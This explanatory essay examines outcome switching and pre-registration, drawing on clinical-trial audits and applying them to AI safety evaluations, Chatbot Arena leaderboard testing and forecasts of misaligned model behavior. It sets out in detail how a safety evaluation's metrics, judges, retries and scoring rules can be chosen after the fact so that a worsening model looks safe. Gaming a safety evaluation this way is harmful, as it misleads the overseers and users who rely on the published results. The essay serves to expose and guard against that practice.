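# Pre-specified primary endpoints and outcome switching in AI safety evaluations

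## What a primary endpoint is and why it is fixed in advance

A primary endpoint is the measurement that researchers choose, before a study begins, as the test of its main claim. The term comes from clinical trials. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and days in hospital, and the researchers state beforehand which of these they will use to judge whether the drug works. If they chose after seeing the results, they could pick the measurement on which the drug did best and present it as what the trial was designed to test.

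AI safety researchers have the same choice to make. A safety evaluation measures how readily a model does harm or helps someone else do it, and developers publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Interpretability studies try to explain which of a model's internal computations produce a given behavior. Both kinds of work produce many numbers, and whoever writes them up decides which one goes in the first paragraph. Few researchers commit to that choice beforehand. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls registering a plan "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

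### Five metrics and one published result

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its new model is less safe than the one it already sells. It compares the two on five metrics (numbers computed from evaluations): the share of harmful requests refused, the share of jailbreaks resisted (prompts written to talk a model out of its rules), and the rates at which the model gives biased answers, agrees with a user's mistakes, and falsely claims to have used a tool. The laboratory tests each metric for statistical significance at the 5% level, so if the two models do not differ on a metric, it will still find a significant difference one time in twenty. It then publishes only one result, that the share of harmful requests refused did not change significantly.

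That sentence may well be true, but its value as evidence depends on whether the laboratory chose refusals as its outcome before or after it saw the results. Readers cannot tell which from the published sentence.

If the laboratory had named the refusal rate beforehand as the metric that decides the question, it would be the primary endpoint. The other four metrics, if also named beforehand, would be secondary endpoints, which support or qualify the main claim without deciding it. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, uses the same ranking and classes every other measurement as exploratory. The FDA's older *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) says that a trial should generally have only one primary endpoint, with an exact definition. "Mortality" is too vague because a team could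 compare either the proportions alive on a fixed date or the whole pattern of survival over a period, and the two comparisons may give different results. "Refusal rate" is just as vague until the laboratory specifies whether a response that lectures the user and then answers half the question counts as a refusal.

Outcome switching means dropping, adding or re-ranking metrics between plan and report without disclosing the change. ("Outcome" is the trial literature's word for a metric.) The laboratory would have switched outcomes if its plan had put jailbreaks first and its report had led with refusals without mentioning the change. Medical researchers have looked for outcome switching systematically. For example, COMPare's *Tracking switched outcomes in clinical trials* counted both the planned outcomes that trial reports left out and the new ones that they added without disclosure.

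Detecting outcome switching requires a record of the original plan, which pre-registration provides. Before they collect or see the data, researchers deposit a dated plan that they cannot alter afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes pre-registration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analyses, and the reporting checklist *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a publicly verifiable, timestamped design among its items. The analysis plan, a more technical document, fixes the tests, the rules for excluding data and the rule for reaching a verdict. Researchers may finish it after registration, as long as they finalize it before unblinding.

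Unblinding is the moment when analysts learn which results belong to which group. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who treat and assess them know who received the drug. A laboratory can do something similar by removing the models' names from the transcripts before anyone scores them. The FDA's 1998 guidance calls for a record of when the team closed the analysis plan and when it broke the blind. According to the guidance, redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding "will almost always be unacceptable", because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

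The kind of claim a result can support depends on these dates. Researchers use confirmatory analyses to test a claim they fixed in advance, and exploratory analyses to find claims to test later. Exploratory work is no less valuable. If the invented laboratory notices an unexpected jump in false claims about tool use, it should report the jump and then test whether it recurs on new prompts.

In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once released by having it continue conversations that users had held with earlier models. Their primary hypothesis was that these forecasts would beat the naive assumption that rates stay the same from one model to the next. A secondary hypothesis was that they would beat forecasts drawn from OpenAI's existing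 set of difficult prompts. The team registered its plan on March 6, 2026, registered revised forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. It found two errors in the registered figures for the rival forecasts only after seeing the outcomes.

Correcting the errors made the team's method look worse. The results did not support the primary hypothesis (p = 0.66, where p is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the method had no real advantage). The secondary comparison still passed the 5% level, at p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues write that it "should not be described as confirmatory", since they had made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. This strict reading of the rule is right, because a team that has seen the outcomes cannot show that it would have searched as hard for errors that biased the results in the other direction. They are less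 strict in the abstract, which reports the comparison with the difficult prompts but omits the failed primary one. The body of the paper reports both.

### False alarms and missed harm

The case for fixing one metric in advance rests on a short calculation. We assume that the invented laboratory's five metrics are independent, so the result on one gives no information about the others.

If the new model is exactly as safe as the old one, each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no difference. The chance that all five do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77.4%. The chance of at least one false alarm is what remains:

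1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

With twenty metrics, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64.2%. Bishop (2023) does the same calculation for six outcomes in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* and gets 26.5%. The FDA's figure for ten endpoints is lower, about 22%, because it counts only the errors that favor the drug, which are half of each 5%. Statisticians call this inflation of the false-positive rate "multiplicity".

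Now let the new model be worse on all five metrics. Whether a test notices depends on its power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the old model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the new one 86%, then 1,000 requests to each model give the test a power of roughly 80%. Give all five tests that power. The chance that every one of them detects the decline is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, so the chance that at least one misses it is

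1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2%

A developer who wants a reassuring result and can choose the metric after seeing the data can therefore find one two times in three, even if the model has become worse on all five metrics. With twenty metrics, the chance rises to 98.8%. If the model has become worse on only one of the five, at least one of the other four will almost always show no deterioration, which is accurate but irrelevant to the metric that got worse.

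Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, distinguish three kinds of power. Marginal power is the chance of detecting an effect on one nominated outcome, which is 80% here. Disjunctive power is the chance of detecting it on at least one outcome, which is 99.97% for the five metrics. Conjunctive power is the chance of detecting it on every outcome, which is 32.8%. A laboratory that publishes all five results will therefore almost certainly publish a warning. If it commits to one metric, it will miss the decline one time in five. If it chooses the most reassuring metric after seeing the results, its chance of reporting the decline falls to 32.8%, although it ran the same tests.

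Larger samples do not reduce the false-alarm rate, because the 5% level fixes each test's error rate regardless of sample size. In simulations from *Big little lies*, a compendium of ways to get a significant result when there is no real effect, choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes produced a false-alarm rate of roughly 40% across group sizes from 30 to 300 people. Larger samples do reduce the risk of missing harm. About two-thirds more prompts per metric would raise each test's power from 80% to 95% and lower the 67.2% chance of a miss to 22.6%. But power is calculated for a decline of a particular size, and the tests could still easily miss a smaller one.

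Metrics taken from the same model are seldom independent. Training that makes a model refuse more will probably shift its scores on harmful requests and on jailbreaks together. If one LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) grades all five metrics, its mistakes may affect all of them. Correlated metrics are partly redundant, so choosing among them gives less opportunity to find a favorable result. The table gives both error rates for two-sided tests at the 5% level with 80% power, assuming every pair of metrics is equally correlated.

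| Metrics available to choose from | No real change: at least one false alarm | Model worse on all: at least one test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| One, named in advance | 5% | 20% |
| Five, correlation 0.8 | 13% | 37% |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 18% | 49% |
| Five, independent | 22.6% | 67.2% |
| Twenty, independent | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Correlation between outcomes substantially reduces this problem only when it is strong. Bishop calculates that six outcomes with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 5.2 independent tests, and that a correlation of 0.8 reduces this to 2.8. Even at 0.8, a developer free to choose among five metrics would miss a real decline nearly twice as often as one who had committed to a single metric.

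### Which result the tester wants

A drug company usually wants its trial to show that the drug works. The trial starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the drug does nothing, and the company needs strong enough evidence to reject it. A developer testing its own model for danger usually wants the null result, that nothing has got worse, so it gets the result it wants unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it.

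A small, noisy trial hurts a drug company that has to demonstrate an effect, but it helps a developer hoping to see none, because too few prompts or an erratic judge makes a null result more likely. The FDA warns in its 2022 guidance that failure to reject the null hypothesis does not make it true and may only mean that the sample was too small. A developer can also quickly rerun an evaluation to see whether the result improves, which a drug company cannot do with a trial. Vaccaro writes that one more experimental configuration with AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, and that abandoned configurations often go unmentioned in the published paper.

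Medicine's methods for handling multiple endpoints mostly protect against false positives. The usual corrections for multiplicity, for example, require stronger evidence from each test, which reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. If an AI lab applied these corrections unchanged when testing a model for dangers, it would be more likely to miss a real one and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

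*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* uses a mathematical model to argue that choosing metrics after the fact does less damage than is commonly thought. A researcher who tries several measures and reports whichever one reaches significance gets more false positives, but also has more chances to detect a real effect, which partly offsets the harm. In the model, the net harm to replication is modest unless real effects are rare. This offset depends on the researcher wanting a positive result, though. A developer who instead picks the cleanest of five independent metrics lowers the evaluation's power to detect a real problem from 80% to 32.8%. The false-alarm rate also drops, from 5% to about three in ten million, but that does not make up for the missed problems for people affected by the AI model.

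Medicine has a closer precedent in its treatment of side effects. According to the FDA's 1998 guidance, most trials aim to show that a drug is not unacceptably less safe than its comparator, and for that purpose missing a real harm is "usually of more concern" than raising a false alarm. The guidance recommends confidence intervals over significance tests here, because a wide interval shows how imprecise the estimate is. It also says that confirmatory trials seldom give conclusive information about safety, since the range of possible adverse effects is very large and some are unforeseeable. The same difficulty applies fully to AI models.

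Some AI safety researchers have reason to prefer a positive result to a null one. An outside group hunting for a dangerous capability wants to find one, and an interpretability team with a new method wants it to work. Williams and colleagues had reason to favor both kinds of result in one study. Two of their three registered hypotheses were that their forecasting method would beat its rivals, and the third was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003%. Specifying a rate made the third hypothesis possible to contradict with data. However, they still had to assume that their audit would catch any new behavior that occurred at least ten times in the sample. If the audit was less sensitive than that, the error would favor the reassuring answer.

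## What audits of clinical trials found

SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, ran Study 329 to test whether its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) helped teenagers with major depression. The 275 patients received paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. The protocol, which set out the trial's design before it started, named two primary outcomes. One was the change in a patient's total score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded to treatment, meaning that after eight weeks their score had fallen by at least half, or to 8 or lower. The protocol also listed seven secondary outcomes.

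Martin Keller and colleagues published the results of Study 329 in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the trial's data according to the protocol and found that neither paroxetine nor imipramine differed significantly from placebo on any of the nine planned outcomes. Keller's team had added four outcomes that were not in the protocol. A co-author of the reanalysis wrote in a blog post (1boringoldman, *study 329 vi*) that "the data was the same" and attributed the opposite conclusions to what each team had counted as an outcome.

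The trial's record of harms had a different problem. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, the reanalysis team obtained the original case report forms, on which trial staff record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the patients. The team judged that the original coders had labeled some adverse events too mildly, such as "mood lability" instead of "suicidality". Le Noury and colleagues concluded that both drugs increased harms. Anyone who compared the 2001 paper with the protocol could have found the four added outcomes but not the miscoded events, because coders can wrongly record an outcome that the protocol specifies correctly.

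The journal has not retracted the Study 329 paper. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about it. Other papers had cited the article 451 times by October 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached its first warning on September 30, 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal had still not finished its own review that April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026).

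### COMPare's audit of five journals

Study 329 is notorious, so it does not show how often researchers change their outcomes. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford, led by the physician Ben Goldacre, measured this in five journals that doctors read and trust: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered every trial these journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines under which researchers should report every planned outcome and explain any change made after the trial began.

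For each trial, a researcher first looked for a public protocol dated before the trial started. Only 29 of the 67 trials had one. For the rest, the team used the last version of the trial's public registry entry from before the start. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome and for any new ones. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours. If a paper declared that an outcome had changed, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

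The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes (76%) and 450 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes (55%). In all, they omitted 386 planned outcomes and added 365 without disclosing that they were new. Only five outcomes switched between primary and secondary.

The 87% figure is coarse, because the average trial had 12 secondary outcomes and leaving out one of them was enough to count as a discrepancy. Unreported primary outcomes matter more, and Goldacre and colleagues found them in 13 trials (19%). They added this count, and a count of public protocols, after their study had begun. They disclosed both additions in the paper, which is all they asked trialists to do when changing outcomes.

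The team also sent the journals a letter about the discrepancies in each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%), after a median delay of 99 days.

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials with discrepancies | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
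| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| NEJM | 22 | 20 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

*NEJM* had the best record on primary outcomes and published none of COMPare's letters. *The BMJ* had the worst record, though this was based on only four outcomes, and it put both letters it received online and formally corrected one of the trials. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to submit a letter about a paper, and took an average of 150 days to publish the COMPare letters it accepted. The sample was narrow, covering five prestigious journals over six weeks, and Goldacre and colleagues acknowledge that editors may have treated their letters differently because they came from an organized campaign.

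### The dispute with the journals

The editors of *Annals* published a long defense, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right about that, since a team can learn halfway through a trial that a questionnaire does not work or that hardly anyone has the event it meant to count. But the defense does not answer COMPare's criticism, because COMPare accepted every change that a paper declared.

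In a comment on Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed as planned*, someone who had worked on trials for 20 years objected that researchers should publish what they find even if they did not plan to look for it. The commenter asked whether Goldacre would have complained about Alexander Fleming's unplanned discovery of penicillin. COMPare's team replied that it did not object to extra outcomes as long as the paper identified them as extra. The commenter was right that unexpected findings should be published, but labeling them as extra does not prevent that. Goldacre and colleagues judged that most of the trialists who answered COMPare's letters in *The Lancet* did not understand what correct pre-specification requires.

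The *Annals* editors had a better case on registries. They described registry entries as often "outdated, vague or erroneous" and said they relied mainly on protocols. An auditor needs an entry that dates from before the trial, so "outdated" is a strange complaint, but "vague" and "erroneous" are fairer. For one *Annals* trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. An auditor who starts from an entry like that may report a discrepancy that is only a clerical mistake. COMPare was exposed to this risk because it had no public protocol to work from in 38 of its 67 trials.

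However, poor registry entries cannot explain most of what COMPare found at NEJM. Of the 22 trials there, 19 had a public protocol dating from before the trial began and 20 had discrepancies, so at least 17 departed from a public protocol.

The *Annals* editors' reliance on protocols was harder to defend, because none of the five *Annals* trials that COMPare checked had a publicly available protocol dating from before the trial began. COMPare objected that the editors were checking papers against documents that readers could not see. The editors may well have checked carefully, but readers could not confirm it. When COMPare asked for one protocol that the journal had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected its statement about that protocol, and in April 2016 it began requiring researchers to submit protocols for publication,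 a change it said it had planned before COMPare raised the problem.

*NEJM* and *JAMA* both argued that they lacked the space to print every outcome. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the same papers included unplanned outcomes. That reply is good but incomplete, because the *NEJM* papers added 63 undeclared outcomes and left out 214 planned secondary ones, so dropping all the additions would have made room for fewer than a third of the omissions. A better reply is that a sentence saying which outcomes are missing and where to find them takes almost no space. *NEJM*'s editors also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol, which is true, but the comparison can take up to seven hours.

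Several editors said the discrepancies did not change the trials' findings, and they may often have been right. Goldacre and colleagues concede that not every discrepancy would alter a trial's overall result, and they did not try to measure how many would. But they argue that tolerating harmless switching makes harmful switching easier to hide. In many cases the papers did not report the results in question, so readers had to trust the editors' judgment.

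COMPare and the journals also disagreed about facts. NEJM's editors told journalists that COMPare had made six errors on ASTRAL-1, a trial of a drug combination for hepatitis C. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six claims. They accept two coding errors among 756 discrepancies across the whole project. No neutral party ruled on these disputes, but the team published its coding sheets for every trial, so the journals and trialists it criticized could check them for mistakes.

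### Earlier and later audits

Other researchers had been finding the same thing for more than a decade. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, had better source material than COMPare. They compared the protocols of 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the 122 articles on those trials. In 62% of the trials, the trialists had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. Chan and colleagues also asked the trialists whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, despite clear evidence that they had.

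Those trials began before registration was common. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require it, which let researchers run audits without access to an ethics committee's files. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked at 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 had been registered on time with a clear primary outcome, and in 46 of those (31%) the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review of this literature, gives the same figure.

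A systematic review by Jones and colleagues (2015) combined 27 such audits, and Goldacre and colleagues compared its results with their own. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the middle half of the audits ranged from 17% to 45%. COMPare's lower figure of 19% covers only planned primary outcomes that went unreported, whereas the review also counted new primary outcomes that nobody had planned, so the difference is not good evidence that reporting had improved by 2015.

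Later audits do not suggest much improvement. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared the registered and published primary outcomes of 212 trials from the pandemic and found differences in 104 (49%). Only 16 of those papers justified the change. It is especially odd that so few did, because trialists studying a new disease in a hurry had unusually good reasons to revise their outcomes.

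The most recent of these audits covers cohort studies, in which researchers follow people who receive different treatments but do not decide who gets which. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in the *BMJ*, screened 9,965 registry records and kept the 124 studies of treatments that had registered within a month of starting, between 2014 and 2016, and had published results by 2024. The primary outcomes had changed in 60 of them (48%), and only two papers explained why. Researchers had dropped a planned primary outcome in 32 studies, demoted one in 32, and added a new one in 25.

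Only 30 of the 124 studies (24%) had fully specified their primary outcomes to begin with. This meant stating what the researchers would measure, when they would measure it, how they would express it for each person (as a change from the start, for example), and which statistic would summarize each group. *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, an earlier analysis of a slightly different sample by Song, Jespersen and colleagues, found that researchers most often omitted the statistic, which only 33 of 127 studies named. A team that registers "depression score at eight weeks" can still choose later between the average score and the share of patients who improved, and an auditor would probably find no discrepancy. The *Annals* editors were therefore right that registry entries are often vague, but the vagueness can hide switching as easily as it can cause false alarms.

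### Why researchers change outcomes

Comparing a trial's report with its plan can prove that they differ, but the comparison alone cannot show why, or that the researchers changed each outcome to flatter their results. The plan for ASTRAL-1, for example, made the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects a primary outcome, and the paper reported it as a secondary one. COMPare rightly counted this as a discrepancy, but the change did not hide a bad result, since only one of the 624 patients on the drug had stopped for that reason.

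Some audits checked whether the changes favored statistically significant results. Mathieu and colleagues could judge this in 23 of the 46 trials where they found discrepancies, and in 19 of those the change favored a significant result. In the *BMJ* cohort audit, the changes favored significance in 44 of 57 studies (77%), either by introducing or promoting a significant outcome or by demoting one that was not significant. In the eight audits that Jones and colleagues found on this question, the changes favored significant results in about half the trials. They thought this was probably an underestimate, because nobody could see the results that researchers had left out.

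These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what careless but honest researchers would produce. Suppose 80% of planned primary outcomes in a field turn out not to be significant. A researcher who demotes outcomes at random will demote a non-significant one 80% of the time, and auditors will record each of those changes as favoring significance. The 77% figure fits deliberate selection, but it could also arise partly this way. To find out, auditors would need to compare the outcomes researchers changed with those they left alone.

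Chan and colleagues came closer to that comparison by examining which of a trial's outcomes the researchers had reported in full. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant efficacy outcomes as for non-significant ones, and the corresponding ratio for harms was 4.7. Trialists or journal editors seem to have preferred significant results of any kind, since trialists who only wanted to make the drug look good would be expected to play down significant harms. However, some of the significant differences may have been harms that were less common on the drug.

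Commercial motives do not explain the pattern well either. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* examined cancer drug trials published in 2015 whose primary outcome was a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. It found switching in 18% of the registered trials, and switching was less common in research with for-profit funding. This may be entirely because drug companies employ people to keep registry entries and papers consistent, while academic teams often do not. In any case, disorganization probably accounts for many of the discrepancies that auditors find.

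Honest motives do not lower the risk of a false positive when researchers choose among outcomes late. The clinical trial auditors counted changes that favored statistically significant results, but in an AI developer's safety report, a change that made the developer look good would often favor a null result.

### Heart trials before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcomes late, trials should report fewer successes once it becomes compulsory. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found such a drop among 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded the trials between 1970 and 2012, and each had cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov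 opened, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005).

Kaplan and Irvin think registration is a likely cause, and one of their findings supports this. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that measure as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. This shows that the later teams had an opportunity to switch outcomes, but not that the earlier teams had done so.

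An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the registered trials are also the recent ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked two possibilities. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo rather than another active treatment had not changed, and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to succeed than the others.

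Better medical care is a stronger alternative explanation. By the 2000s, heart patients in both arms of a trial were often already taking statins, aspirin and blood-pressure drugs, so a new treatment had fewer heart attacks left to prevent. The share of trials that used a placebo stayed stable, but this does not rule out the explanation, because patients on placebo in 2005 were getting much better treatment than those in 1975. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Trial methods also became stricter in other ways over the same decades, for example in how independent committees monitored the results.

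Registration probably explains part of the drop, but Kaplan and Irvin's data are not enough to determine how much. If registration caused the whole drop, about six in seven of the early successes would have come from flexible outcomes. That is hard to believe, because large trials in that period established that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Registration also prevented too little outcome switching to have had so complete an effect, since Mathieu and colleagues found that nearly a third of properly registered trials published a different primary outcome. A more direct test would be to compare the protocols of the 17 early successes with their published papers, as Chan and colleagues did for the Danish trials.

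## How much choice of metric a safety evaluation leaves open

AI evaluations are quick to rerun, so a developer can change how it measures safety as well as which measurement it reports. The table lists ten measurement choices that can alter a safety score, each with two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale | A late version from training |
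| Prompt | The harmful request alone | The request preceded by a customer's usual instructions |
| Scaffold (the software around the model) | One question and one answer | A program that splits up the task and gives the model tools |
| Sampling settings | The least random setting | The setting most users get |
| Retries | One attempt per request | Ten attempts, counting the worst |
| Refusals in a test of dangerous knowledge | Count them as wrong answers | Leave them out |
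| Scoring rule | Any harmful detail counts | Only usable instructions count |
| LLM judge | The developer's own model | A rival's model |
| Benchmark subset | Every request | Only requests that reviewers agree are harmful |
| Threshold | Accept up to 2% harmful answers | Accept up to 5% |

An evaluation that involves ten choices with two options each can be run in 1,024 ways. Vaccaro lists 31 choices for experiments with AI agents, including how much computation each model may use and the order of the instructions in a prompt.

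Some choices of metric can greatly change a result. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request on 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will comply at least once in ten attempts 18.3% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the second is the better guide to deliberate misuse, since someone who wants a harmful answer will ask again.

The scoring of refusals matters most in tests of what a model knows. Suppose a model is asked 200 questions about dangerous biology, answers 120 correctly and 40 wrongly, and refuses the other 40. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. A developer that had set its danger threshold at 70% could therefore report the model as either below or above it. Counting refusals as wrong is the riskier choice here, because a jailbreak might get the model to answer the questions it refused.

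An LLM judge can distort a score most when the behavior is rare. If 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the judge catches them all but also flags 4% of the harmless ones, it will report 59, nearly three times the true number. A developer that switched to a more lenient judge after seeing that figure might well be correcting a mistake. But the switch would also give it a much better result to publish, and it would have had less reason to look for the mistake if the first figure had been low.

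The scaffold can also affect the result. In Gringras's main analysis, a scaffold that splits a task into parts and combines the answers lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points.

Readers usually cannot tell which version of a model produced a published score. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the underlying model several times.

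### Vaccaro's anchoring simulation

Vaccaro varied several of these choices at once to see how much they could change a single result. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. Psychologists have replicated the effect many times in humans.

The simulation used nine models from three families, three system prompt conditions (a human-like persona, an incentive, or no system prompt), three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five estimation questions, and two rules for outliers. Together, these give 2,430 specifications of one experiment. For each, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor had no effect and positive if it pulled the model's estimates toward it. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

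The results ranged from negative values, where the models moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported that language models anchor like people, that they do not anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. Vaccaro points out that the researcher could even claim to have confirmed the finding in three models. Because there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, this would be weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds.

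The full range overstates how much freedom a careful researcher would have. Some of the nine models may really anchor more than others, and a researcher who averaged all five questions would get less extreme results than one who reported a single question. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration of what selective reporting could achieve, and it does not measure how often researchers report selectively.

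Vaccaro argues more broadly that hidden searching is easiest when a study is cheap to rerun and there are many defensible ways to run it. Experiments with AI agents meet both conditions. Psychologists also have many choices, but they have to recruit and pay more people for each new version of an experiment. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less to choose.

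Automated safety evaluations fit this description well. Even those that use a standard benchmark leave the scaffold, the judge and the sampling settings open. The argument applies less to uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, because they have to recruit participants.

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that pre-registration is worth much when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that pre-registration is necessary because such experiments are so cheap, and that medical researchers already register reviews of published studies, which anyone can reanalyze for almost nothing. A related objection is that outsiders can cheaply rerun an experiment if its code is public. Vaccaro answers that they can reproduce only the version the researchers chose to publish.

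Outsiders could still try other versions of an evaluation themselves, which would be an advantage over medicine, but they would need access to the same model and permission to test it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or might discourage it by barring some competitive uses.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented evidence of what developers have done, rather than what they could do, comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. The scores measure what users like rather than safety, so the evidence from Chatbot Arena is only about how developers report results.

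In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the unreleased models that companies tested on the leaderboard site LMArena between January and March 2025. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 if the site's image leaderboard is included. Google tested 10. LMArena did not require companies to publish these variants' scores, so a company could test many and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

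The team could not see the private scores, so it tested what a company might gain by submitting models of its own. It submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. The gap was noise, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from it. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the team assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points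 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new votes arrive.

The experiment's margins of error, about 21 points either way, allow a rough estimate of the effect of luck. If 27 identical models were scored with that much uncertainty, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average (treating the margins as 95% intervals). Luck therefore probably adds 10 or 20 points, which is enough to move a model past several others but far less than 100.

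A company can gain more by testing variants that differ from each other. LMArena thinks this is good because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the company releases the variant that earned the score, but Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is one person's account, but it is the most direct evidence here that a developer chose what to report after seeing the scores.

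Under rules introduced in May 2025, LMArena lets every developer test several variants (LMArena, 2025). If a developer tested more than ten in parallel, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until it has collected 2,000 new votes. This deals with luck reasonably well, since the new votes come after the selection. The developer still receives the scores of unreleased variants privately and does not have to publish them.

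*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked across the industry for signs that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report or report scores selectively. It compared estimates of models' capabilities from nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score with estimates from ten on which none had. Either practice should have made the developers' models look better on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and it was not designed to catch a single developer choosing its numbers for a single release. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every company does what LeCun described.

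### Changes to safety frameworks

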